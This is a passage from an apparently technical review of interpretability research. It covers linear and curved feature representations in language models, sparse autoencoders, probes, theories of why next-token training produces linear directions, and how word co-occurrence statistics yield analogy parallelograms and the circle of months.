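| Separate subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
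| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Networks with enough room therefore do develop separate subspaces, although the onion intervention works on them too.

The onion code contradicts more of the linear representation hypothesis than the other shapes do. Circles and helices refute the strong version if "direction" means a single line. They are compatible with a broader version, in which every feature has its own small subspace and the model adds the features' vectors together. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in this sense. The curve for character counts also fits the broader version because it lies in a small subspace, even though a longer vector doesn't mean a higher count. The onion code refutes the broader version as a claim about all neural networks, because the positions share one space. It still stores tokens by adding vectors, but the vectors' lengths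 indicate position instead of intensity. The evidence for the onion code comes from small recurrent networks on an artificial task, not from a transformer.

### Do dictionaries and probes capture these shapes?

Sparse autoencoders build activation vectors from straight directions, but they can still represent a curve. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two clean ways to do this. The autoencoder can use a small, fixed group of directions that can be combined to produce any point on the shape. Or it can tile the shape, with each direction active on only one stretch, such as one day of the week.

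Researchers trained five types of autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama3.1-8B, where they had found curved shapes for features such as ages, temperatures and colours. Reconstructing a shape took many more directions than it had dimensions, and these directions overlapped and partly duplicated one another, which the researchers call dilution. In the case of calendar years, some directions followed the last digit, so they were active every ten years, and others followed the decade. Someone who inspected a single direction would think it detected a few particular years and would miss the curve.

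The direction vectors alone don't show which directions belong to the same shape. Engels and colleagues used cosine similarity to find their circles, but in a small test with three directions per shape, it failed to group the directions for days, colours and temperature. Statistics on which directions are active together, or exclude each other, separated the three groups clearly. Researchers also used these statistics to find a previously unknown shape that represents the degree of measurement error in scientific texts.

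A larger dictionary helps, but less where the activations are strongly curved. Near any point, a curve is close to its tangent line. For a circle of radius 1, the gap between them is about 0.005 at a distance of 0.1 from the point and 0.02 at a distance of 0.2. With more directions, a dictionary can approximate the curve with shorter straight pieces and smaller errors, but a sharper bend needs more pieces for the same accuracy.

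In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect in 844 published autoencoders covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. In the larger model, one measure of curvature accounted for 93% of the variation in this rate between layers. Geometry also predicted the rate better than layer depth did when tested on blocks of layers left out of the fitting.

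In real models, shapes with more local dimensions tend to be more curved, so the team also built 150 artificial shapes in which dimension and curvature varied independently. Among shapes with at least seven dimensions, dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature mainly determined how much error remained with the largest dictionary, and flat shapes left almost none. The experiments don't show whether a large enough dictionary would eliminate the remaining error.

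An alternative is to build the dictionary from curved pieces. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace each entry's single projection with a weighted sum of squared projections:

activation of entry = λ₁(v₁ · h)² + λ₂(v₂ · h)² + …

Suppose v₁ and v₂ span the plane of the weekday circle and both weights are 1. If the circle has radius 1 around zero, this sum of squared projections is 1 for every day, so a single entry detects the whole circle. The separate projections are still needed to tell which day it is. Dooms and colleagues report that entries combining several projections reconstruct language-model activations with less error. Because the projections are squared, h and −h give the same result, so the method cannot tell a feature from its opposite.

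Linear probes can work almost perfectly and still miss structure that their directions share. Linear probing of the Othello model described earlier uses 192 directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states (mine, yours or empty). *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) fits one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state. A linear map turns the activation vector into a matrix B, and the score for a square being in a given state is rᵀBf.

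This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. The vectors for the squares reflected the rows and columns of the board, and a slightly larger version of the probe reproduced the directions of the separately trained linear probes almost exactly. The result is consistent with the linear account of Othello, since rᵀBf is still a linear function of the activation vector, but it shows that the 192 directions are related to one another. The saving in parameters is smaller than it looks, because softmax depends only on differences between scores, so two directions per square, or 128 in total, would be enough for the linear probes.

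### Separating straight and curved parts

Tangents also offer a way to split an activation vector without knowing its features. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to Track Your Tangent Space*, start from the manifold of all activation vectors that occur at a layer. The tangent space at a point contains the directions in which one can move a tiny distance without leaving this manifold. If a feature has a direction v and a strength of 2, it contributes 2v to the activation. Changing the strength moves the activation along v, the same direction as 2v, so the feature's contribution lies in its own tangent space.

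On a circle centered on zero, the tangent at each point is perpendicular to the vector from zero to that point, rather than parallel to it as for a linear feature. For example, at the point (0.6, 0.8), the tangent direction is (−0.8, 0.6), and their dot product is −0.48 + 0.48 = 0. Projecting an activation vector onto its tangent space should therefore keep the linear features and remove the circular ones. For other curves, the separation is only approximate and depends on the choice of zero point.

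The method worked well on a small network trained both to add numbers on a circle and to reconstruct a list of independent values. Keeping only the tangent part preserved the reconstruction but reduced addition to chance. Keeping only the remainder preserved addition but ruined the reconstruction.

Mackey and colleagues also apply tangents to the J-lens, which averages the effects of tiny changes to an activation vector. They prove that if activations are sums of orthogonal feature directions with randomly varying positive strengths, a version restricted to tangent directions gives, for each feature, a weighted average of how much the later activation changes when that feature is present instead of absent. On a curved manifold, the result also depends on the curvature. They also prove that the full J-lens partly measures responses to activation vectors that never occur, so its readings can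 differ between models that behave identically on real text. Restricting the lens to tangent directions made it substantially worse, so those responses are informative in practice.

The ordinary J-lens gave better readings when applied to only the tangent part of each activation vector. In Qwen-2.5 7B, the readings improved on five of six sets of prompts and stayed about the same on the sixth. Arithmetic was an exception in the other two models. In OLMo-2 7B, arithmetic readings improved with only the part outside the tangent space, and in LLaMA-3.2 3B they got worse with either part alone. These arithmetic results fit the evidence for circles and helices in arithmetic. However, the J-lens applies a linear map to activations, so it may be better at finding linear features than curved ones.

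## Why would next-token prediction turn concepts into directions?

A transformer can represent a feature without giving it a single direction, as it does when it places weekdays on a circle or numbers on a helix. Yet many features do have a single direction, even though training only rewards the model for predicting the next token. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two explanations, one based on regularities in the text and the other on gradient descent, the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the prediction loss. Other researchers have looked for the cause in the transformer's architecture.

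### Hidden concepts behind the words

Jiang and colleagues assume that hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as royalty and gender, generate the text. Each combination of values corresponds to exactly one token, so royal and female gives "queen", while female but not royal gives "woman". A context determines some concepts and leaves others open. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next token is "king" or "queen", with probabilities that depend only on how common male and female royals are.

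The language model never observes these concepts. It learns a final activation vector f(x) for each context x and an unembedding vector g(y) for each token y, and predicts with the usual softmax:

probability of y after x is proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y))

In this simplified model, f and g are tables with one adjustable vector for each kind of context and one for each token. The model has no attention or feed-forward layers, so any directions that emerge must come from the data, the softmax formula and the training method.

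### The same odds in every context

For the first explanation, let Δ₁ = g(queen) − g(king) and Δ₂ = g(woman) − g(man). The softmax formula gives, for any context x:

f(x) · Δ₁ = log [P(queen) / P(king)]
f(x) · Δ₂ = log [P(woman) / P(man)]

Suppose both log-odds equal the same constant k in every context that leaves gender open. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

f(x) · (Δ₁ − Δ₂) = k − k = 0

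The vector Δ₁ − Δ₂ is therefore orthogonal to the whole space these activation vectors span. This means Δ₁ and Δ₂ have the same projection onto that space, but their components orthogonal to it can differ in any way. For example, suppose two contexts have activation vectors (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, 0), and k = 1. Both Δ₁ = (1, 2, 5) and Δ₂ = (1, 2, −3) have a dot product of 1 with each activation vector. The first two coordinates have to match, but the third can be any number.

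The premise holds most simply when the concepts are independent, for example when women make up the same share of royals as of other people. If 40% of the royals in a text collection were women but 50% of other people were, the log-odds would be −0.41 for "queen" against "king" and 0 for "woman" against "man", and the derivation would fail. For concepts that depend on one another, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result, in which the difference vectors for one concept share a low-dimensional subspace instead of a line.

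Even with independent concepts, the premise covers some odds that the text doesn't determine. In this model, for example, "woman" and "man" both have zero probability after "The ruler of a kingdom is a", so the odds between them are undefined. The derivation assumes that the model has learned the same k for them anyway.

The equal-odds explanation also leaves out contexts that settle gender, such as "She is the", because the logarithm of a zero probability is undefined. But these are the contexts a gender direction should pick out. In all the others, the dot product with Δ₁ is k, so it can't distinguish between them. If men and women are equally common, k is 0, and the part of Δ₁ and Δ₂ that has to match is the zero vector. Equal odds alone therefore can't explain a useful gender direction.

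### Pushing impossible words apart

The second explanation starts from the contexts that the first leaves out. Let f₊ be the activation vector of a context that says only that the next word is female, and f₋ that of a context that says only that it is male. After the first, "king" is impossible, and after the second, "queen" is. To learn this, the model has to make two probability ratios as small as possible:

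P(king) / P(queen) after f₊ = exp(−f₊ · Δ₁)
P(queen) / P(king) after f₋ = exp(f₋ · Δ₁)

Jiang and colleagues take the sum of these two terms as the loss. Minimising this loss amounts to a classification task in which Δ₁ must have a positive dot product with f₊ and a negative one with f₋. Many vectors satisfy this, and lengthening any of them brings the loss closer to zero. A training method's tendency to arrive at some of these equally good solutions rather than others is called its implicit bias.

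Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for tasks of this type, gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction. Among vectors Δ₁ of a given length, the one in this direction makes the smaller of f₊ · Δ₁ and −f₋ · Δ₁ as large as possible. For example, if f₊ = (2, 1) and f₋ = (−1, 1), then Δ₁ = (2, −1) makes both values 3. A vector of the same length along (1, 0) gives about 4.5 and 2.2, so its smaller value is below 3.

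Each training step adds some of f₊ to Δ₁ and subtracts some of f₋, with more weight on whichever context currently has the larger error. Any part of Δ₁ that is orthogonal to both contexts never changes, so it becomes negligible relative to the rest as Δ₁ grows. The same happens to Δ₂ and to the corresponding vector for every other pair of words that differ only in gender, because training uses the same two contexts for all of them. These vectors therefore converge in direction, with the cosine between them approaching 1. This doesn't require equal odds or independent concepts.

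If the context vectors are trained too, f₊ − f₋ ends up pointing the same way as the word differences. Jiang and colleagues prove this for starting vectors that are orthogonal and equally long, and random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly both. The same direction can then be used to read gender and to change it. This could also make ordinary angles meaningful, which the training objective alone doesn't do. Park and colleagues showed that models with very different angles can make identical predictions, but gradient descent from a random start may still make some of these models more likely than others.

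Orthogonal directions for unrelated concepts can arise in a similar way. If language and gender are unrelated, evidence that a text is French doesn't change the odds of male versus female. The change this evidence makes to the activation vector must then have a zero dot product with the gender difference. If that change also points along the word direction for French, the directions for French and gender are orthogonal.

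These proofs cover only a small part of training, with one concept, two contexts and unlimited training time. Training on other contexts can move the vectors in different directions. In an illustration with three concepts, Jiang and colleagues trained a model only on contexts that determined the values of the first two together. The direction for the second concept then depended on the value of the first, as if the step from "king" to "queen" differed from the step from "man" to "woman". Training on a wider variety of contexts made the directions match.

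Real text also contains few impossible continuations. If "king" sometimes follows "She is the", the best value of f₊ · Δ₁ is finite. The value that training approaches then depends on the actual odds, which may differ from one word pair to another.

### From simulations to LLaMA-2

Jiang and colleagues simulated text from their model with three to seven concepts. They drew the dependencies between concepts at random, along with the probabilities, so the odds for a concept usually weren't the same in every context. Each trained model had as many dimensions as there were concepts. The table gives the average cosines between difference vectors for the same concept, where 1 would mean perfectly parallel:

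| Number of concepts | Between word differences | Between context differences | Between word and context differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

Linear structure also emerged in experiments that left out some contexts or concept combinations, used fewer dimensions, or used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. But seven yes-or-no concepts produce only 128 tokens, and no real vocabulary has a word for every combination of its concepts.

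The match in LLaMA-2 was much weaker. Jiang and colleagues took sentences from books in two languages, averaged the differences between their final activation vectors, and compared the result with the word directions for 27 concepts. The French–Spanish sentences matched the directions for language pairs better than those for unrelated concepts. The highest cosine was about 0.35, well above the chance level of about 0.02 but far below the 1 that the theory predicts in the limit.

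They attribute the difference to the complexity of language and to concepts that need more than one dimension. In the work of Park and colleagues, reading and steering vectors correspond only under a suitable inner product. The cosines may therefore also be low because gradient descent hasn't aligned the two vectors, even though LLaMA-2 represents language linearly.

### Several words for the same concepts

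Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption that every combination of concepts has its own token. They also allow concepts with more than two values. Under certain conditions, they prove that the final activation vector is approximately a linear function of how likely each combination of concepts is, given the context:

f(x) ≈ A × [log P(combination 1), log P(combination 2), …] + b

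Here A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed vector. To see how this gives gender a direction, suppose two contexts differ only in how strongly they suggest a woman, and gender is independent of the other concepts given the context. Going from one context to the other then changes the entries for all female combinations by one amount and those for all male combinations by another. Each row of A sums to zero, so adding the same number to every entry has no effect, and only the difference between the two amounts matters:

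f(x₂) − f(x₁) ≈ (change in the log-odds of female against male) × a

The vector a is the sum of the columns of A for the female combinations, so it is the same for every such pair of contexts. Stronger evidence moves the activation further along this vector. By the same reasoning, a concept with seven values can span up to six dimensions, so the theory doesn't require the days of the week to lie on a line.

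The proof requires demanding conditions. The context and the next token together must almost determine the hidden concepts. There must also be a set of reference tokens, one more than the number of dimensions, that suggest nearly the same concepts but have unembedding vectors that span the whole space. "King" and "queen" can't both belong to this set because they suggest different genders. The matrix A is built from the differences between the concepts these tokens suggest, so making those differences smaller shrinks the formula's main term as well as its error.

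Liu and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory in Pythia and LLaMA-2, using the same 27 concepts. Each concept's difference vector aligned with the weights of a linear classifier for that concept, and much less with the weights for other concepts. This agrees with the theory but is weak evidence for it, because a classifier fitted to the same word pairs will usually point roughly along their difference, and unrelated vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway.

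### Does the architecture require directions?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the transformer architecture makes linear representations necessary. They call the matrix multiplications in attention heads and in the unembedding step "linear interfaces", and prove that any feature a model transmits through one must occupy the same subspace in every context.

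Suppose a later component reads the feature as w · h, where h is the activation vector and w is a fixed vector. If two contexts give the same reading, their activation vectors can differ only in directions orthogonal to w, so only the part of h along w affects the reading.

However, the definition of a "communicable" feature already requires that a linear function can recover it. The theorem shows that a linear readout, because its weights are fixed, uses the same direction in every context. It doesn't show that the features a model needs must be linearly readable.

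A feed-forward layer, for example, can use a feature that no linear function can read. Let a and b be two coordinates that are each 0 or 1, and let the feature be "exactly one of them is 1". Two neurons are enough to compute it:

ReLU(a + b) − 2 × ReLU(a + b − 1)

XOR is 1 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1). The colour of an Othello disc has the same structure. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem may not cover features used in nonlinear steps, such as the scores that determine how much weight attention gives each token.

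In one experiment, researchers replaced the linear unembedding of a two-layer transformer with a small nonlinear network and trained the model to divide numbers modulo 97. The nonlinear output reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20%. This gap couldn't have occurred with a linear output, because an accurate linear output is itself a successful linear probe. In some training runs, however, the numbers formed a circle and the linear probe succeeded too. So training with a nonlinear output doesn't reliably produce linearly readable answers. This is compatible with the proofs of Jiang and colleagues, whose model has a linear output.

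Saurez and colleagues also found that the same direction can identify a concept across quite different phrasings. In LLaMA3-8B, they used the activations for country names as directions and projected descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" onto them, without further training. The best attention head identified the right one of five countries 83% of the time, compared with 20% by chance, though choosing the best of many heads makes the 83% somewhat optimistic.

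### Do equally good models share their directions?

Identifiability theory is about how much a model's predictions determine about its internal vectors. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) applies it without assuming any hidden concepts. The paper proves that the unembedding differences g(easiest) − g(easy) and g(luckiest) − g(lucky) are parallel, in the components that affect predictions, if and only if the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy" are the same multiple of the log-odds of "luckiest" over "lucky" in every context. Parallel directions therefore correspond to a regularity in the model's predictions, which probably comes from the text if the model predicts well.

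If two models make identical predictions, either both have these parallel directions or neither does. The directions only need to be parallel in the coordinates that affect predictions. Suppose the differences between word vectors match in the first two coordinates but not in the third, and every activation vector has zero in the third coordinate. The third coordinate then doesn't affect the output, so the differences count as parallel even if they point in very different directions in the full space.

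Researchers often see parallel differences in real models without first removing the coordinates that are irrelevant to prediction. Marconato and colleagues suggest that these models may use all their dimensions for prediction, or that the architecture or training method keeps the irrelevant coordinates small. If models use all their dimensions, the representations of any two models of the same size with identical predictions differ only by an invertible matrix, as in the examples from Park and colleagues. This could explain why the same directions recur in different models, but not why the text has the regularities that produce them.

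Real models never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that nearly identical predictions don't guarantee similar representations. Suppose four tokens have unembedding vectors of length 10 that point north, east, south and west. Each context has an activation vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as the correct next token's vector. The correct token has a score of 10, the two beside it have 0 and the opposite one has −10, so the correct token gets a probability of 99.99%.

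If the east and south tokens swap positions, along with their contexts, every correct token still gets a probability of 99.99%. But the contexts for the north and south tokens, which used to point in opposite directions, are now at right angles. No linear map can produce this change, because linear maps keep opposite vectors opposite. Lengthening the unembedding vectors makes the two arrangements' predictions even more similar without bringing their geometries any closer. Nielsen and colleagues found a similar effect in trained image classifiers, although wider networks learned more similar representations in their experiments on artificial data.

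The gradient descent explanation relies on vectors growing longer in this way. Different geometries can then give nearly perfect predictions, so explaining shared directions requires accounting for the training method.

### From the final layer to the middle

Like the theory of Park and colleagues, the proofs by Jiang, Liu, Marconato and their respective colleagues cover only the final activation vector. But probing and steering often work best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues also report that the nonlinear representations in their survey came most often from the final layer, where the theory predicts linear representations.

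In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) tested a property from Marconato's theory at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. They asked each model about a sentence's language, tense, subjectivity or truth. Then they fitted a linear probe to predict the model's answer probabilities from its activations on the sentence without the question.

In Llama, the probe predicted the answers about language and tense well from the early layers on, but it predicted those about subjectivity and truth best in the middle layers. Llama's answers about subjectivity were slightly less accurate than always choosing the more common label, so the probe was partly predicting Llama's mistakes. The predicted probabilities often became less accurate in the last layers, and in Gemma they always did. The final layer can still be highly linear. For tense, the average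 divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities in that layer was 0.02 in Llama, compared with 0.23 in Gemma.

Part of the decline may come from how transformers pass information between positions. Attention at later positions reads the intermediate layers of earlier positions, but never the output of their last block, which is used only to predict the next token. If the sentiment of a review is useful for predicting words further on, it must therefore be present before the last block, which can then discard it. This would explain why a feature fades in the last layer, but not why the middle layers represent it linearly.

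If the layers between the middle and the end of the model were approximately linear, as the J-lens assumes, parallel word differences at the end would correspond to parallel directions in the middle. But real layers are only partly linear, and this argument can't explain why features are often clearer in the middle than at the end.

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate training runs produce nearly the same intermediate activations, apart from rotations, reflections and shifts, if training fully determines the network's outputs and its later layers barely distort small distances. The later layers don't have to be linear. The bound on the remaining difference is proportional to √(2L + L²), where the later layers stretch or shrink distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. The square root is 0.14 for a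 distortion of 1% and 0.46 for 10%.

Such a result would support comparing angles across training runs, which Yao and colleagues called for. But it concerns whether representations are stable, and a stable representation could be a circle rather than a direction. Transformers may also distort distances too much for the bound to be useful. When Gurnee and colleagues gradually blended two country names, the middle layers switched abruptly from one country to the other.

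The implicit bias of gradient descent may also operate inside the network. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) analyses a simplified attention layer in which a trainable vector determines which tokens receive weight. If the direction of this vector converges during training, its limit is a maximum-margin direction that separates the selected tokens from the rest. The same bias aligns the word differences in Jiang's theory, but the proof covers only a single layer with fixed token embeddings, whereas the middle of a deep transformer has many layers that change together.

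## How do word statistics produce parallelograms, circles and curves?

The theories of Jiang, Liu and their colleagues start from hidden concepts. Another line of work starts from counts of how often two words appear near each other. In simple models that learn only from these counts, the counts are enough to predict the parallelograms behind word analogies, the circle of months and the curve of historical years.

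### Patterns in a table of word pairs

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, counted co-occurrences in English Wikipedia for the 25,000 most common words. Let P(i) be the probability of word i, and P(i, j) the probability of finding words i and j together within a window of 16 words, where closer pairs count for more. If the words were unrelated, P(i, j) would equal P(i)P(j). The normalised co-occurrence measures the departure from this:

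M(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

The value is 0 for pairs that occur together as often as chance predicts, and it lies between −2 and 2. A pair that occurs together 1.5 times as often as chance predicts has a value of 0.5/1.25 = 0.4. The logarithm of that ratio, which linguists call pointwise mutual information, is close to this at log 1.5 ≈ 0.405.

The values form a table, or matrix, with one row and one column for each word. In 2025, Karkada, Simon and colleagues showed that word2vec approximately solves a simple problem, which is to find word vectors w whose dot products match this table:

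w(i) · w(j) ≈ M(i, j)

With fewer dimensions than words, the match usually can't be exact, and the best solution uses the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector here is a list of numbers, one for each word, and multiplying it by the table scales every number by the same factor, called its eigenvalue. Each eigenvector describes a pattern across the vocabulary, such as positive numbers for royal words and negative numbers for others, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly that pattern contributes to the table.

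Here is a made-up table for four words:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| queen | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| man | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| woman | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Multiplying the matrix by the royalty pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) gives 1.6 times that pattern, and multiplying it by the gender pattern (−1, 1, −1, 1) gives 0.4 times that pattern. These multipliers, 1.6 and 0.4, are eigenvalues of the matrix, and its other two eigenvalues are zero. To get the word vectors, we scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. This places "king" at (0.63, −0.32), "queen" at (0.63, 0.32), "man" at (−0.63, −0.32) and "woman" at (−0.63, 0.32). The step from "king" to "queen" is the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so the four words form a parallelogram.

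### Parallelograms from yes-or-no attributes

The parallelogram is exact because royalty and gender contribute to the table separately. A pair gains 0.4 if the words match in royalty and loses 0.4 if they don't, and gender adds or subtracts 0.1 in the same way. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why real text might have this form. It describes each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes and assumes that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. The ratio P(i, j) / P(i)P(j) is then a product with one factor per attribute. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each attribute adds its own term to the table. Each word vector becomes a constant plus a fixed contribution from each attribute, and analogies hold exactly, however strong or weak the attributes are.

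Without the logarithm, the table also contains patterns that combine attributes, such as one that is +1 for "queen" and "man" and −1 for "king" and "woman". In that coordinate, king − man + woman gives −3, while "queen" is at +1, so the analogy fails. A combined pattern can be stronger than a single attribute. In the simplest version of the model, an attribute's eigenvalue is proportional to its strength, and a combined pattern's eigenvalue is proportional to the product of its attributes' strengths. If royalty has a strength of 0.9, gender 0.8 and plural 0.1, the royalty–gender combination (0.72) ranks well ahead of plural. On Wikipedia text, vectors based on the logarithm did better on the Google test's analogies than vectors based on the ratio.

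*Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) and *Analogies Explained* (2019) had already derived linear analogies from pointwise mutual information, under certain conditions on the words involved. The attribute model explains where such conditions could come from. Unlike the theory of Jiang and colleagues, it also tolerates missing words. In a simulation with 12 attributes, the analogies still worked after Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the words and added noise to the rest.

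In 2020, Chiang and colleagues found that analogies still work even if one removes every sentence that contains both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen". The model also explains this surprising result. With eight attributes, the table has 256 words and 65,536 entries. Only 256 of these entries, or 0.4%, belong to pairs that differ in gender alone. The rest still carry the gender pattern, because "king" also occurs more often with other male words. Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding entries to zero in their Wikipedia data and found little loss of accuracy.

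### Why the months form a circle

Time of year has more than two possible values. Karkada and colleagues found what they call translation symmetry among the months: how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mainly on the gap between them. Moving both months forward by the same amount leaves the value roughly unchanged, so January and February are about as closely associated as November and December. In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked this on a smaller sample of Wikipedia and found that the average for each gap accounted for 87% of the variation between pairs of months.

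Such a table is called circulant, since each row is the row above shifted by one place. Its eigenvectors are waves. To see why, place the months 30 degrees apart on a circle and multiply the table by the wave cos θ. The result for a month at angle θ is the sum of the wave's values at all the months, each weighted by its co-occurrence C(g) at a gap of g months. The months g places before and g places after have the same weight, so together they contribute

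C(g) cos(θ + 30°g) + C(g) cos(θ − 30°g) = 2C(g) cos(30°g) × cos θ

This is the original wave times a number that doesn't depend on the month. The whole sum is therefore also a multiple of cos θ, which makes the wave an eigenvector. The same calculation works for sin θ, with the same eigenvalue, and for waves with two or more cycles per year. The vector for a month is then

w = (a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, a₃ cos 3θ, …)

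The first two coordinates trace a circle, and the later ones add ripples to it. Their sizes depend on how quickly co-occurrence falls as the gap grows. In Wikipedia it falls roughly exponentially, as exp(−gap/σ), with a correction because the calendar repeats. If we count six months as a distance of 1, the size of each wave, in the limit of many evenly spaced words, is

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²)), where k = πn

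With σ = 1, the sizes are about 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15 for one, two and three cycles per year. The variance is proportional to the squares of these sizes, so the circle accounts for about 59% of it. In three dimensions, the strongest ripple rises and falls twice around the circle, bending it into a saddle shape.

Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shape both in word vectors trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the vectors for all 365 dates followed the predicted curves. The stretches between months in these word vectors therefore contain meaningful points, unlike the gaps between weekdays that Gupta and colleagues examined in Llama.

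The theory predicts the relative sizes of the waves well, but not their absolute scale. One reason is that it assumes the table has no negative eigenvalues, whereas about half of those for Wikipedia are negative. The word vector for "May" also lies off the circle because the word is a verb as well as a month, so the team left it out when computing the main directions. In Gemma, "May" on its own stayed off the circle at every layer. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moved towards its proper place as the layers processed the context. A single fixed vector per word cannot adjust to context in this way.

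### Years, maps and what a probe can read

Historical years follow the same rule as months, except that the sequence doesn't loop from 2020 back to 1700. The eigenvectors are still waves, but they don't fit a whole number of cycles into the period. With σ = 1, the slowest covers about 0.65 of a cycle and the next about 1.05, and plotting one against the other gives an open, bent curve. The Wikipedia vectors for 1700–2020 followed such a curve, with kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that co-occurrence doesn't depend only on the gap between years. Gemma splits numbers into single digits, so years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also had similar activations.

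For places, which need two coordinates, Karkada and colleagues built a table of the 48 contiguous US states in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centres. The states are too unevenly spaced for an exact formula, so the team computed the table's eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors changed slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma. In Gemma, the team had to skip the strongest pattern because it reflected which states have two-token names, such as "West Virginia".

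If years lie on a curve and places on a curved sheet, it may seem strange that a linear probe can read dates and latitudes. The explanation is that waves can add up to a straight line. For a coordinate x between −1 and 1,

x = (2/π) × [sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …]

A linear probe can estimate x by adding up the first few of these waves. One wave leaves 39% of the variance in x unexplained, five leave 11%, and ten leave 6%. Karkada and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r for a line and 1/√r for a map, where r is the number of dimensions the probe can use. A latitude direction can therefore exist even if the representations of places form a curved surface.

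Some researchers have taken successful probes for place and time as evidence that language models build a model of the world. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much plain word vectors can do on the same data, which contain nearly 40,000 places and 37,500 historical figures. For word vectors, Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words. The table shows R², the share of the variation that a linear probe accounts for on names it was not fitted to:

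| Source of the prediction | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Average for the true country or century | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The transformers do much better, but the last row shows that a method can score high by getting little more than the country or century right. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and actual latitude was only 0.35 for Llama-2 and 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz held out a whole continent at a time, every method did worse than guessing the average position of the held-out places.

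Part of the transformers' advantage is that they can identify which person or place a name refers to. Barenholtz tested this with vectors that represent Wikipedia articles instead of words. On the names they covered, these vectors matched Pythia on coordinates and Llama-2 on year of death without processing context. However, each name had already been linked to the right article, and Llama-2 still located places more precisely, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km for the article vectors.

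These results fit the wave theory, in which the strongest patterns vary slowly and so reveal the region before the exact position. They also show that ordinary associations between words can supply much of the information used to read a place's latitude from its vector. In GloVe, for example, names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and names of southern places were closer to "dengue".

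### Removing the months' own statistics

The circle does not come only from how often months occur with one another, because it remains when those numbers are deleted. Karkada and colleagues set the normalised co-occurrence of every pair of months to zero, as if months appeared together only by chance, and then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors for the whole vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months (again without "May") still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products of their vectors came close to the deleted values.

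The information survives in other words. "Ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach" and "hurricane". Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a favourite time of year tᵢ, around which it becomes more frequent:

P(i at time t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here g is a bump that is highest at zero and averages to zero over the year. If words depend on each other only through the season, averaging over the year gives

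P(i, j) / P(i)P(j) = 1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' favourite times. All seasonal words therefore share the same waves, and the eigenvalues of these waves grow in proportion to the number of such words. The months' own entries are just 12 × 12 = 144 numbers, too few to disturb a pattern that many other words support.

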